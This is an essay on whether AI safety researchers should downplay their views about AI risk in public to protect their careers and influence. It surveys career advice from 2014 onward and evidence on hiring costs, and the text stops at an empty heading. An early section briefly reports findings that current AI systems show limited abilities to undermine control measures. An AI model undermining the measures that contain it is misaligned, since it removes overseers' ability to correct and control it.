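# Should AI safety researchers keep a low public profile?

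## What keeping a low profile means

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since the 2010s, people in the field have disagreed about how openly to discuss the dangers that worry them most, and newcomers have often heard that they should say little until they hold influential positions. In this debate, keeping a low profile means deliberately limiting what one says in public about AI risk, or how visible one's connection to it is, in order to protect influence. A researcher who avoids interviews only because she dislikes them is not keeping a low profile in this sense, because she isn't doing it to protect influence.

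For years, discussions about AI safety took place largely in private among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Part of the field now tries to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

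### The field and what it fears

Technical AI safety looks much like other research on machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence, covers methods such as interpretability (examining a model's internal components for signs of trouble), using some AI systems to oversee others, and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Other people in the field write policy proposals, advise officials or run campaigns.

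AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction or permanent loss of control. The term excludes more familiar worries, such as lost jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might give up control passively, by handing over more and more decisions, or AI systems might actively undermine the measures meant to contain them.

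Researchers disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the danger uncertain. The Singapore Consensus, from July, cites evidence that current systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about components of the danger, not as proof that these systems could cause all of it. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), scored existing experiments for validity and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios. It attributes this to immature tests and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. A researcher who says little about extinction may therefore be withholding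 a firm view, or may simply be uncertain.

Many careers in AI safety are tied to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. Its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, reports tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries, with projects that range from malaria nets to pandemic policy. Participants look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and AI risk seemed to fit. The introduction estimates that a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful. It also says that people inspired by the movement helped to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the movement's own account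 and is unlikely to understate its achievements, but effective altruism has in fact funded and staffed much of AI safety.

The movement's introduction refers readers to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The organisation's guide *Which jobs best advance your career?* describes a typical route into AI safety research. A graduate named Bilal left a cosmology PhD after one week, read the organisation's advice, took a programming job, studied machine learning on the side, went through a series of fellowships and ended up doing interpretability research at DeepMind. Someone who takes a path like this may get mentors, references and funding from a single social circle, so the argument about low profiles concerns affiliations as well as opinions.

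### Posts with influence

Inside influence is the power to affect decisions from a post in a government or an AI company. The United States matters most because its federal government has jurisdiction over the most prominent frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and over key parts of the chip supply chain.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes who does what in Washington. Members of Congress have personal staff who handle a portfolio of policy areas as well as everything from scheduling to constituents' problems. Committee staff are more involved in writing legislation and tend to have more influence on AI policy. In the agencies, civil servants carry out policy and stay on when the administration changes, while political appointees set direction and leave with the president who chose them. Even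 fairly junior people can make a difference, because politicians don't have time to master every subject and rely on people they trust.

Think-tank experts work outside government, so strictly speaking they don't have inside influence. Their influence depends on officials reading and believing them. In practice, people move between think tanks and government, and junior think-tank jobs are a common first step towards working in Congress or the executive branch.

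Researchers at AI companies have power because few people can do their work and their employers want to keep them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* reports that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google staff signed a letter that halted the company's use of AI for military targeting. It adds that Google has since announced full cooperation with the US government on "all lawful purposes", so the victory may not have lasted.

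To get any of these posts, a person needs what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, meaning whatever lets someone have more effect later. *Career capital* (Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours, May 2026) divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", which is how long someone could live without an income. Credentials are signals that convince future employers, and they include reputation and a writer's blog. Public statements can therefore add to a person's career capital or reduce it.

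Whether a statement sounds respectable or cranky depends on the Overton window, the range of views that a person can state in a given setting without listeners dismissing them as extreme. The original idea covered only policies. In the 1990s Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, observed that one can arrange policies on a scale from more government intervention to less, and that at any time only a band of neighbouring policies is politically acceptable. His colleague Lehman (2009), who helped to name the window after him, stressed that politicians mostly react to it. They can support a policy inside the window with relative safety, but supporting one outside it risks a hard re-election campaign. Journalists later extended the term to acceptable public discourse in general, which is how The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the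 Overton window* defines it. People use this wider sense in arguments about AI risk. The setting matters a good deal there, because a remark about human extinction that passes as ordinary conversation at a Berkeley meetup may not pass in a congressional office.

### Five practices and one question from a reporter

A researcher might privately believe that the race among AI companies could well end in human extinction and that governments should stop it. Ishual and Bagiński claim in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who join AI companies to make AI safer hold roughly this view of the race. If a reporter called her and asked whether the AI race is dangerous, her full answer would be that it could kill everyone and that governments should end it. Five different practices are called keeping a low profile, and each would change how the call goes in a different way.

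1. Not seeking attention. She has never pitched an article, posted about the race or offered herself for interviews, and the reporter found her name in a conference programme. When he asks, she gives him the plain answer and goes back to work.
2. Leaving out one's view. She explains how companies test their models before release, accurately and at some length, and never gets to whether the race is dangerous. Or she declines to comment.
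3. Softening one's view. She tells him that there are some unlikely but serious risks and that companies should manage them responsibly.
4. Hiding an affiliation. She may be as blunt as she likes about the race, but she asks him to describe her as "a computer scientist" and keeps quiet about the effective altruist foundation that pays her salary.
5. Stating a view one does not hold. She tells him that competition keeps the companies honest and that extinction is science fiction.

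If the researcher leaves out her view by declining to comment, the reporter knows that he has no answer, but if she talks fluently about testing instead, he may think that he has one. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) gives some evidence that refusals are common. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked public figures to endorse it before publication. Of those he asked, most people working in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book in private.

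Softening is harder to spot, because it depends on what the speaker believes. Soares gives the example of someone who says that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. The remark is candid if bioweapons are the speaker's main worry, but it is softening if the speaker expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone and mentions a smaller danger because listeners will accept it more easily. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. A transcript of that dinner could not show whether anyone was softening, so claims about how common softening is rest mostly on what people report about their own private views or those of their friends.

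Politeness is a separate matter. Soares accepts any amount of courtesy, including telling a senator that he is free to disagree, as long as the speaker says what she thinks the central problem is. One commenter on his post agreed that people who share their concerns should do so without embarrassment, but was not convinced that they should always share them. That position is coherent, because someone can sometimes stay silent without softening what she says when she does speak.

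A researcher who hides her affiliation with a foundation conceals something about herself, but she may still state her opinion of AI openly. She can hide the affiliation to different degrees, from never mentioning it to removing it from her CV. If a reporter asks about it and she denies it, she is saying something false, though only about herself.

Someone can adopt one of these practices without the others. 80,000 Hours now urges people who want policy jobs to write online about AI policy and become known for it. A person could do so for years without mentioning her concern about extinction. A congressional aide might have no public presence but be completely frank in private with the member she works for. Two people who recommend a low profile may therefore be recommending different conduct, and someone who thinks it sensible to avoid interviews may think it plainly wrong to lie in one.

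### What a low profile is not

Keeping a low profile is different from withholding dangerous information. If the researcher knows a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model, she has good reason not to tell the reporter how, since anyone who read the method could use it. She can withhold it and still tell him that the race could kill everyone. She would be withholding the method to protect the public from misuse, whereas the purpose of a low profile is to avoid losing influence because of what listeners might think of her.

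Someone keeping a low profile is free to speak and chooses not to, whereas confidentiality is a duty imposed by others. A company may require an employee to keep quiet about unreleased models, and an official with a security clearance may not repeat classified material. The law can loosen such duties. 80,000 Hours points to recent statutes in California and New York that require frontier AI companies to protect whistleblowers, and to a bill in Congress that would protect employees from retaliation for reporting safety vulnerabilities. It can be hard for a reporter to tell confidentiality from a low profile, because someone who would simply rather not talk can also say "I can't discuss that."

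Some people speak only within their expertise. A researcher may decline to discuss immigration or taxes with a reporter, or tell him that military strategy is outside her field. Some communicators recommend this restraint as a strategy of its own, and she can practise it while being completely candid about AI. It becomes a low profile only if she also uses it to avoid discussing the danger of AI, on which she has a considered view.

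### Who has to choose

The reporter's question puts different people in different positions, and the right answer for one of them may be wrong for another.

Students have the least to lose today and the longest wait before they reach the post they want, though the length of that wait depends heavily on the career path. Todd notes that hardly anyone reaches Congress in their twenties, but 80,000 Hours also describes a woman named Elena who was working on pandemic prevention at the White House at 21. Students often don't yet know which post they will want, so they can't tell whose opinion of their early statements will matter.

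A congressional staffer faces more definite constraints. The job is almost always partisan, and past associations with one party, including donations, can prevent a person from working for the other. She has influence through private advice, so she loses less by staying silent in public than an advocate would. A think-tank expert has to publish, so silence is impractical, and she must decide how strongly to state her views.

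Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that safety research has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, but she compared suspicion of the AI safety community to how people feel about a religious recruiter. Academics answer to colleagues and hiring committees, so they might talk easily about AI risk but hesitate to disclose their ties to that community.

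For an employee of a frontier AI company, the reporter's question is about her employer and partly about herself, since 80,000 Hours warns that work at such companies may speed up the risks that brought her there. She can still answer candidly without resigning. Soares's examples of frank speech include someone at an AI company who thinks nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but is trying to build it because he expects to do it better than the next person.

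## Where the advice came from

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more capable than people could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking soon voiced similar fears in public, and some prominent AI researchers ridiculed them. The advice to keep a low profile developed over the following years. Some of the advice was written down, and that part is much milder than "say nothing until you are senior".

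### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known joke came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and by 2015 worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub carried on 27 February 2015, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle and overcrowd Mars, but nobody could do anything useful about that yet.

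Ng's joke had an argument behind it. He pointed out that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he was more worried about jobs. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms and didn't give a date.

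Ng kept using the comparison. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard him apply it to killer robots at a San Francisco conference that March. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer he first wrote for Quora, he applied it to "evil superintelligence", which is closer to Bostrom's subject. By March 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he was also saying that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the more serious problem of job losses. On that view, someone who talked about extinction was wrong and was also getting in the way of people with a real problem to solve.

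A student who hoped to work in machine learning could reasonably guess from these remarks that a senior figure like Ng would think less of an applicant who feared superintelligence, even though Ng didn't threaten anyone's career.

Other critics were ruder. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists terms they used for the concern and the people who held it, including "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific", "technopanic" and "AI weenies". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is hardly neutral, since he compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, and insults collected from many articles are weak evidence of how the average researcher talked. He also records politer doubts. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence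 explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy suspects that sensational press coverage hardened such attitudes, because researchers came to associate every mention of AI risk with the *Terminator* films.

### Closed doors and an upbeat letter

Some people tried to make the subject respectable. Over a long weekend in January 2015, a few weeks before Ng's interview, the Future of Life Institute, then a few months old, brought AI researchers to San Juan to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel together. Selman, Bostrom and Musk all spoke at a three-hour session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

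The organisers did not admit journalists. They also applied what they called Chatham House Rules, under which nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. They said openly that they did this because they wanted "candid and constructive discussions".

The documents from the meeting were much gentler than the title of that session. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, describes them as predominantly upbeat. The open letter described some potentially disruptive consequences of AI, but it also expressed hope that AI could eradicate disease and poverty.

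The significance of this is easy to exaggerate. Meetings of officials and executives often exclude the press, and the institute later posted the programme, slides from many of the talks and a group photograph with everyone's name. A letter that people with very different views can all sign will usually be mild, even if nobody deliberately softens it. Still, the weekend gave the young field an example of handling AI risk by talking frankly in private and publishing something a sceptical engineer could accept.

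Two of the people in the photograph, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four others. The paper is about "accidents" in machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. An engineer could work on accidents without holding any opinion about superintelligence, so the word made the subject easier to raise at a machine learning conference. It also fitted the research, which dealt with problems that people could study in existing systems. We can't tell from the word alone whether the six writers were avoiding ridicule, being precise, or both.

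### Silence for the sake of AI research

Yampolskiy's survey includes an objection he labels "Keep it Quiet". Its proponents argued that public talk of AI risk could cause AI research to lose funding and lead to government regulation. They feared another AI "winter", a period when funding for the field and interest in it decline, and had some general concern about AI's reputation.

This objection and the advice to keep a low profile both lead to silence, but for different reasons. People who said "keep it quiet" wanted to protect AI research from the effects of safety concerns, while people who advise a low profile want to protect the influence of those who hold the concerns. Yampolskiy lists the objection under "biased objections" and doesn't answer it separately. He had already argued that researchers whose careers and funding depend on unobstructed AI development have a conflict of interest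 when they judge its dangers.

He gives one example of someone acting on this worry. After a paper appeared about people deliberately designing malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted its authors to express concern about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. He doesn't name the researchers or say whether they asked for anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he quotes at length, had also encountered this attitude. Russell's list of ways people deflect discussion of the problems includes the claim that "it's best not to mention them at all".

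Yampolskiy's survey has a list of objections that he leaves for future work, and one line in it mentions the fear that important AI researchers would get angry and retaliate. This is the closest the survey comes to a career worry. He doesn't attribute the fear to anyone or discuss how common it was, but including it suggests that by 2021 he saw professional retaliation as one of the familiar reasons for avoiding the topic.

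### Research first, advocacy later

80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in June 2017. Brundage was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. He estimated that less than a tenth of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. The rest concerned matters such as driverless cars and drones. 80,000 Hours has since updated the guide, and its reading list now runs to 2022, so some sentences may not have been in the original.

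Brundage divides the work into research, jobs in government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment. He counts "building broader awareness" of important problems as advocacy, so he regards telling people about AI risk as legitimate work. He ranks advocacy below research "at the moment" because there were few good proposals to promote in 2017, not because of what listeners would think of the speaker. He adds that advocacy might become critical if the eventual solution needed support from many groups.

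Brundage discusses reputation in a separate passage on how people can do more harm than good. Someone might encourage an arms race by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a country an edge over its rivals, without saying enough about cooperation. They could also "discredit the field" with poor analysis, or by "framing the problem in a non-credible or sensationalist way". Brundage tells readers to be cautious and to base their efforts on detailed discussion with experts.

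How much this restrained people depended on what they considered sensationalist. Any mention of extinction might have seemed so to a reader who had just seen Ng's interview. Brundage evidently disagreed, because an appendix to the same guide gives "a non-negligible chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction" if AI systems with problematic goals become capable enough. He objected to describing the risk badly, but was willing to describe it on a public website.

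Brundage's advice about jobs was blunter. He told readers to try to get into "the most influential and relevant position possible", since someone high up in a government or a major AI company is more likely to determine policy as AI matures. He thought it would probably be years before putting long-term AI policy into practice, as opposed to researching it, became especially critical, so readers had time to reach such positions. He also suggested that many people would need to work on short-term issues first, to build the skills and credibility for more pressing questions. A person could follow that suggestion honestly by working on rules for driverless cars, which do need them. But if she chose that subject to avoid mentioning long-term AI policy, and spent years known only for her views on driverless cars, she would in practice be keeping a low profile.

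Someone who followed all the advice in other passages would leave a fairly visible trail. Brundage's main recommendation is to "dive in headfirst". He tells readers to go to AI conferences, talk to researchers, join Facebook groups on AI safety and take part in local effective altruism groups.

### Waiting for a clearer picture

Three months later, Carrick Flynn (2017), who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, posted career advice on an online forum for effective altruists. He stressed that he was writing as a member of the community, not for the institute.

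Flynn thought nobody knew whether there should be a national AI laboratory, whether companies should be strictly liable for AI accidents, or whether intellectual property rules for machine learning should be tighter or looser. In his view, the answers depended on large, tangled questions about how advanced AI would arrive and who would control it. Only a few people seemed able to break those questions into pieces that others could study, a skill he called "disentanglement research", and until they made progress, most would-be reformers had nothing reliable to push for. Acting anyway could do lasting damage, because it is hard to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

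He reported "a wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely, and he agreed with it. But he thought it was safe to recommend at once that governments fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments.

In the meantime, Flynn recommended that people build career capital through graduate school, internships and posts with influence, especially in the US federal government, so that a large group would be ready to "mobilize quickly" when the direction became clear. He tied the wait to that condition and gave no date. Around 2020, a reader noted that three years had passed and asked him for an updated assessment.

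Flynn advised people to hold back policy proposals, but he did not advise them to hide their concern. He told them to attend effective altruism meetups even when it was inconvenient, and to contribute to forums and newsletters. His list of useful careers includes communications, public relations and lobbying. A reader could have followed all of the essay's advice and still told reporters that AI might kill everyone, as long as she didn't recommend a specific policy, such as a liability rule.

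One commenter disagreed with the advice to wait and asked readers to "increasingly question the consensus around inaction". The commenter accepted that policy recommendations would rest on weak evidence, but thought this might always be true, so waiting for certainty could mean waiting forever. Other people would not wait. China had released a national AI strategy a few months earlier, a Washington think tank had started an AI programme, and policymakers in Washington had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks about AI's strategic importance. If AI strategists made no recommendations, less careful people would make them instead and gain the reputation for it. Early influence also tends to grow, and whoever explained AI to officials first could teach them to see it as a safety problem before somebody else taught them to see it as a military advantage.

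The commenter added that being more visible might make AI strategy look more legitimate, whereas the usual case for a low profile treats visibility as a risk to one's credibility. The commenter gave reasons but no data, and said the comment was "not a call for immediate action". However, the commenter correctly predicted that AI would not stay neglected for long.

Another commenter doubted that clever outsiders could work out a strategy by theorising. The commenter argued that if ten smart effective altruists drew up hypotheses about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience in medicine could refute them in minutes. This commenter wanted people to enter institutions early and learn from working in them, which supports Flynn's career advice for a different reason. A third suggested that people who cared about general AI should take part in policy on present-day AI but "make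 it clear that this is the first battle in a war". This third commenter wanted people to gain the credibility that Brundage hoped would come from short-term work, without hiding their larger worry.

The people who wrote this advice knew each other. Brundage thanks Flynn and Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours for feedback on the guide, and Flynn thanks Brundage for comments on the essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. These ties may also help explain why Flynn could speak of a consensus, since very few people were working on long-term AI strategy.

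### Fragile fields

Wiblin and Howie Lempel, who is also in the Puerto Rico photograph, later wrote an article about how well-meaning people do damage, which 80,000 Hours published in October 2018. In the original introduction, which 80,000 Hours' *New article* reproduces, they argue that the first people to work on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on the field's reputation, on whether others enter it, and on early decisions that may be hard to undo. They call such fields "fragile" and give reducing extinction risk as an example.

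80,000 Hours has since revised *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which now mentions the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The current version calls policy and strategy for transformative AI possibly the riskiest area that the organisation recommends. People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups whose interests conflict.

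Several of the mechanisms concern publicity. In one example, an enthusiast pitches a new idea to every millionaire who might be interested, before thinking through the objections. The donors find the pitch naive and become less willing to meet anyone with a similar idea, so other people lose grants as well as the enthusiast. Mediocre work can do similar harm, because outsiders judge a field by the work they take to be typical of it.

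First impressions also last, and 80,000 Hours uses itself as the example. In its early days it promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), partly because the idea easily got press coverage. Many people still think this is the organisation's top recommendation, even though it has said several times that most people shouldn't do it. Journalists draw on what earlier journalists wrote, so an early story can keep shaping later ones. This is the best evidence in the article because 80,000 Hours is describing its own experience. But the example concerns a charity's slogan, and a warning about extinction might spread or fade differently.

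The article also briefly describes the unilateralist's curse, in which harmful acts happen too often because any one of many well-meaning people can act alone. The resulting advice is mostly about preparation. Newcomers should usually work in an area for one to three years before leading high-stakes projects, and run their plans past informed people. When in doubt about the risk to the field's reputation, they should "consider sharing the work privately with a specific group rather than posting it publicly". That comes closer to recommending silence than anything in Brundage or Flynn, but it covers only doubtful cases and may not date from 2018. The article also warns against letting perfectionism and worries about reputation get in the way of useful work, and asks people to be honest.

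In the 2018 introduction, Wiblin and Lempel expected that the people most likely to take their advice to heart would be cautious ones, "the folks who least need this advice". If that happened, a moderate warning would have had little effect on reckless people while silencing those who were unlikely to embarrass anyone.

### What people report hearing

A newcomer in 2018 could have combined these texts into a stronger rule. Brundage told her to aim high and avoid sensationalism, Flynn told her to hold off on policy, and Wiblin and Lempel told her that a mistake could hurt the whole field. The obvious way to follow all of this advice was to say little until she had a senior post, though none of them wrote that. We would need personal testimony to know whether people drew that conclusion themselves or passed it on in conversation.

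Flynn writes in a footnote that he had personally heard thoughtful people make "at least minimally plausible" arguments that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. In the same conversations he had heard that openness might be bad and invasive surveillance might be good. He describes the arguments as tentative and weak, made by people who were exploring possibilities and did not hold them firmly, and he found them very counter-intuitive. The footnote is good evidence that people around the Future of Humanity Institute discussed the dangers of publicity by 2017, but not that anyone told Flynn to keep quiet. In the body of the essay he includes the hazards of attention and reputation among the questions that still needed research, so he at least did not think the matter was settled.

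Nate Soares, who was also in Puerto Rico, writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people regularly call him "just an idealistic rationalist who's enamored by the virtue of truth" when he urges them to speak plainly about AI risk. This suggests that they thought a softer message was more pragmatic. But he published the piece in 2025 and was describing recent conversations, so it can't show what students heard a decade earlier.

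Neither man recalls anyone in the 2010s telling him to stay silent until he was influential. People may well have given such instructions, since friends often give each other career advice in conversation, which leaves no record. A writer who claims that the movement told its members to hide their views needs testimony from people who were told this, because the career guides do not support the claim.

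### Regrets

The strategy worked in one respect. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the field's earlier efforts produced a steady supply of capable people, who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. But some people in the field came to think it had neglected everyone else.

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Three said it had underestimated the potential to win over the public and get policy passed. They said most people in AI safety had long considered governance a dead end, hoped to solve the technical problem themselves, and trusted that whoever built the first human-level AI would use the solution.

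Jamie Bernardi and Holly Elmore explained the field's silence in ways that have little to do with ridicule. Bernardi blamed a mistrust of governments among rationalists (an online community devoted to clear reasoning that overlaps with AI safety), along with a lack of faith that people could solve coordination problems. Elmore thought researchers had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they already found fun. If both are right, some people in the field stayed quiet because they saw no use in public opinion rather than to protect their influence, and they would have said little even if nobody had laughed at them.

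Elmore and another interviewee, Richard Ngo, objected to the pursuit of inside influence. She condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals", such as getting into a powerful position at an AI company to shape the values of the first human-level system. Ngo thought the field was too inclined to seek power, whether by raising money, gaining influence in companies and governments, or keeping information secret. Outsiders can't easily distinguish people who collect power for good reasons from people who simply want it, and he said many had come to deeply mistrust AI safety as a result. He would rather the field earned legitimacy by being open and explaining the risks in a way the public could follow. His complaint counts against the advice of 2017, because it implies that quietly placing people in high positions can damage the credibility a movement is trying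 to protect.

Other interviewees thought the field had said too much, or said it badly. Four complained about people or groups pushing extreme or weird views, and some named the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky or the protest group PauseAI. David Krueger disagreed. He thought people were too scared of sensationalist phrases such as "AI might take over", which in his opinion get attention and communicate the concern clearly.

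These are small numbers, and McLean asks readers to take the results lightly. He chose the interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early AI safety organisation, was available. When three people name a mistake, the other 14 may agree, disagree or not have discussed it. The interviews also took place after ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream political subject, and by then it was much easier to see that the public might listen.

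Ben Cottier's regret was more practical. He thought AI safety should have been better prepared for AI risk becoming mainstream, with more coherent arguments and reasonable replies to objections. The commenter who argued with Flynn in 2017 had given a reason to expect this lack of preparation, saying that ideas improve once they are public and both supporters and critics can work on them.

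## Whether speaking out costs a person influential jobs

The most practical reason for keeping a low profile is that employers may not want someone who has said alarming things in public. Brundage told readers in 2017 to aim for the most influential post they could get, and anyone who followed that advice had a motive to protect her reputation on the way. None of the career guides from those years sets out the full argument for silence, but it needs something like these five claims:

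1. An influential post lets a person do far more about AI risk than she could do by speaking early.
2. Public statements lower her chance of getting the post.
3. Statements are permanent, while she can end her silence whenever she likes.
4. She will get the post before governments and companies make the decisive choices about AI.
5. Once she has the post, she will use it.

Doubt about any one of these assumptions weakens the case for staying quiet to get an influential job, because a person who gets the job too late, or never uses its influence, has gained nothing by staying quiet.

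### What a post is worth

80,000 Hours argues for government work with an example from drug policy. American voters broadly supported federal action on opioids in the 2010s, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mainly dealt with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. On this view, public demand alone doesn't produce good regulation. Somebody has to draft sound language and get it through other agencies, which is often harder than coming up with the idea. Opportunities to change policy can also open and close quickly, and people already in government can act on them.

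The example supports insiders less than it seems to, because Congress and the agencies already employed people who knew about drug policy, and the laws still aimed at the wrong part of the problem. It does show that a campaigner who only wins over the public may get a law passed without solving the problem.

*The career and the community*, a 2019 essay for effective altruists, argues more generally for patience. It claims that the work people do in their first few years is usually much less valuable than what they can do later, and offers the guess that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. Someone who first builds expertise elsewhere might be more than ten times as valuable when they return. The essay presents these claims as assumptions and describes the last as very uncertain. It is about jobs and doesn't discuss public statements, but the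 same reasoning applies to them, because few people will notice a student's opinion piece about extinction, while a committee aide can change the text of a bill.

One reason to lower the estimate, though, is that somebody else would fill the post if she didn't. For this argument, the value of the post is therefore the difference between what she would do in it and what the next candidate would do. The same essay discusses how much worse the sixth-best applicant for a job is than the fifth-best, and that question applies here too. If she loses a Senate job to someone just as competent and just as worried about AI, the world loses very little, even though she is worse off.

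A government job may also be less useful than it looks from outside. 80,000 Hours warns that government staff mostly work with people who don't prioritise AI safety, so it can be hard to keep their own work focused on it. It thinks the risk of accidentally doing harm is higher than in most other AI governance careers, partly because governments are slow to reverse mistakes. It adds that people may never find out whether a policy they helped to pass did any good. It also advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, since promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time.

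A few jobs, such as working for a committee that is writing an AI law, could still plausibly matter more than early public statements. This is much less plausible for government jobs in general, but a student who stays quiet to protect an unspecified future job is usually assuming that it holds for them too.

### Seen and not heard

A reader of an online careers post asked whether policy staffers are supposed to be "seen and not heard". The careers adviser who wrote the post had worked in political staffing, and he partly agreed. He thought people who want to be staffers or join think tanks should be thoughtful about how they present themselves online. Early on, they should earn trust by doing good work on the topics they are given, even if they would prefer others. But he thought being known matters a great deal in policy, perhaps among a small group who can vouch for you. He suspected that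 most people are too cautious about their online reputations, and that many hiring managers would rather read a thoughtful blog post than judge someone from a CV.

This is one adviser's opinion, and it doesn't show what would happen to an applicant who had written about extinction. It suggests that staff can become well known privately without speaking out in public, so the advice to be "seen and not heard" is partly about sharing views in private.

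The testimony about political donations is more detailed. Direct contributions to candidates in the United States are public record, searchable by donor name. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) is for people who work on AI safety and are considering donating to sympathetic politicians. Its author, a technical person who had talked to about seven people in policy, reports that many people who went into policy regret their past donations.

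How much a donation matters depends on the job. Around 4,000 political appointees serve the president directly, and the White House has always screened them for loyalty. The author had heard many stories like that of someone who missed a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The civil service employs about 2.4 million people, and its recruiters traditionally don't look at donations. The author had heard speculation that the Trump administration was testing civil service applicants for party loyalty, which would be illegal, but didn't think anyone was checking systematically. The author estimated that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats made it about 20% harder to become a civil servant at the time. Donations didn't seem to matter much for technical jobs below leadership level.

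These are second-hand stories and one person's estimates. The author says reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the bar for an item was too high or too low. Regrets are also a biased sample, because someone who loses a job over a $25 donation will remember it for years, but nobody can tell which of her donations helped a candidate win. The author worries that people will be too cautious because harm to their careers is much more noticeable than the benefits of donating. Similarly, a researcher would know if she had lost a job because of an interview, but she'd probably never hear from a listener who changed his mind.

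The presidential office that vets appointees does look at what candidates have said, but according to the author it seems to care more about donations, and it may miss statements that are hard to find. The essay includes a rough points system to help readers decide whether they suit a Republican administration well enough that they should avoid donating to Democrats. The threshold is 11 points. A security clearance adds four points and running an organisation adds three, while having donated to Clinton, Biden or Harris subtracts two. Statements that sound "woke or anti-Trump" subtract half a point if someone could dig them up, and very partisan ones that are easy to find, for example in a newspaper, subtract a further point. The author calls the exercise "kind of silly", and the exact numbers mean little, but they roughly indicate what a person with contacts in Washington thought recruiters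 cared about.

The list counts visible ties to AI safety or effective altruism against a person, as well as partisan statements, but not having said that AI is dangerous. A researcher can tell a reporter that the AI race could kill everyone without taking a side between the parties. If she adds that the president is a fool for allowing it, that partisan remark is probably the one that would lose her an appointment.

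There is fairly good evidence that partisan donations hurt a person's chances of getting influential jobs, weaker evidence that partisan statements do, and very little evidence that statements about AI risk do. Some employers surely would reject an applicant who talked about extinction, but nobody seems to have counted how many. The available anecdotes fall well short of showing that every public statement will ruin a person's chances.

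### What the rules forbid

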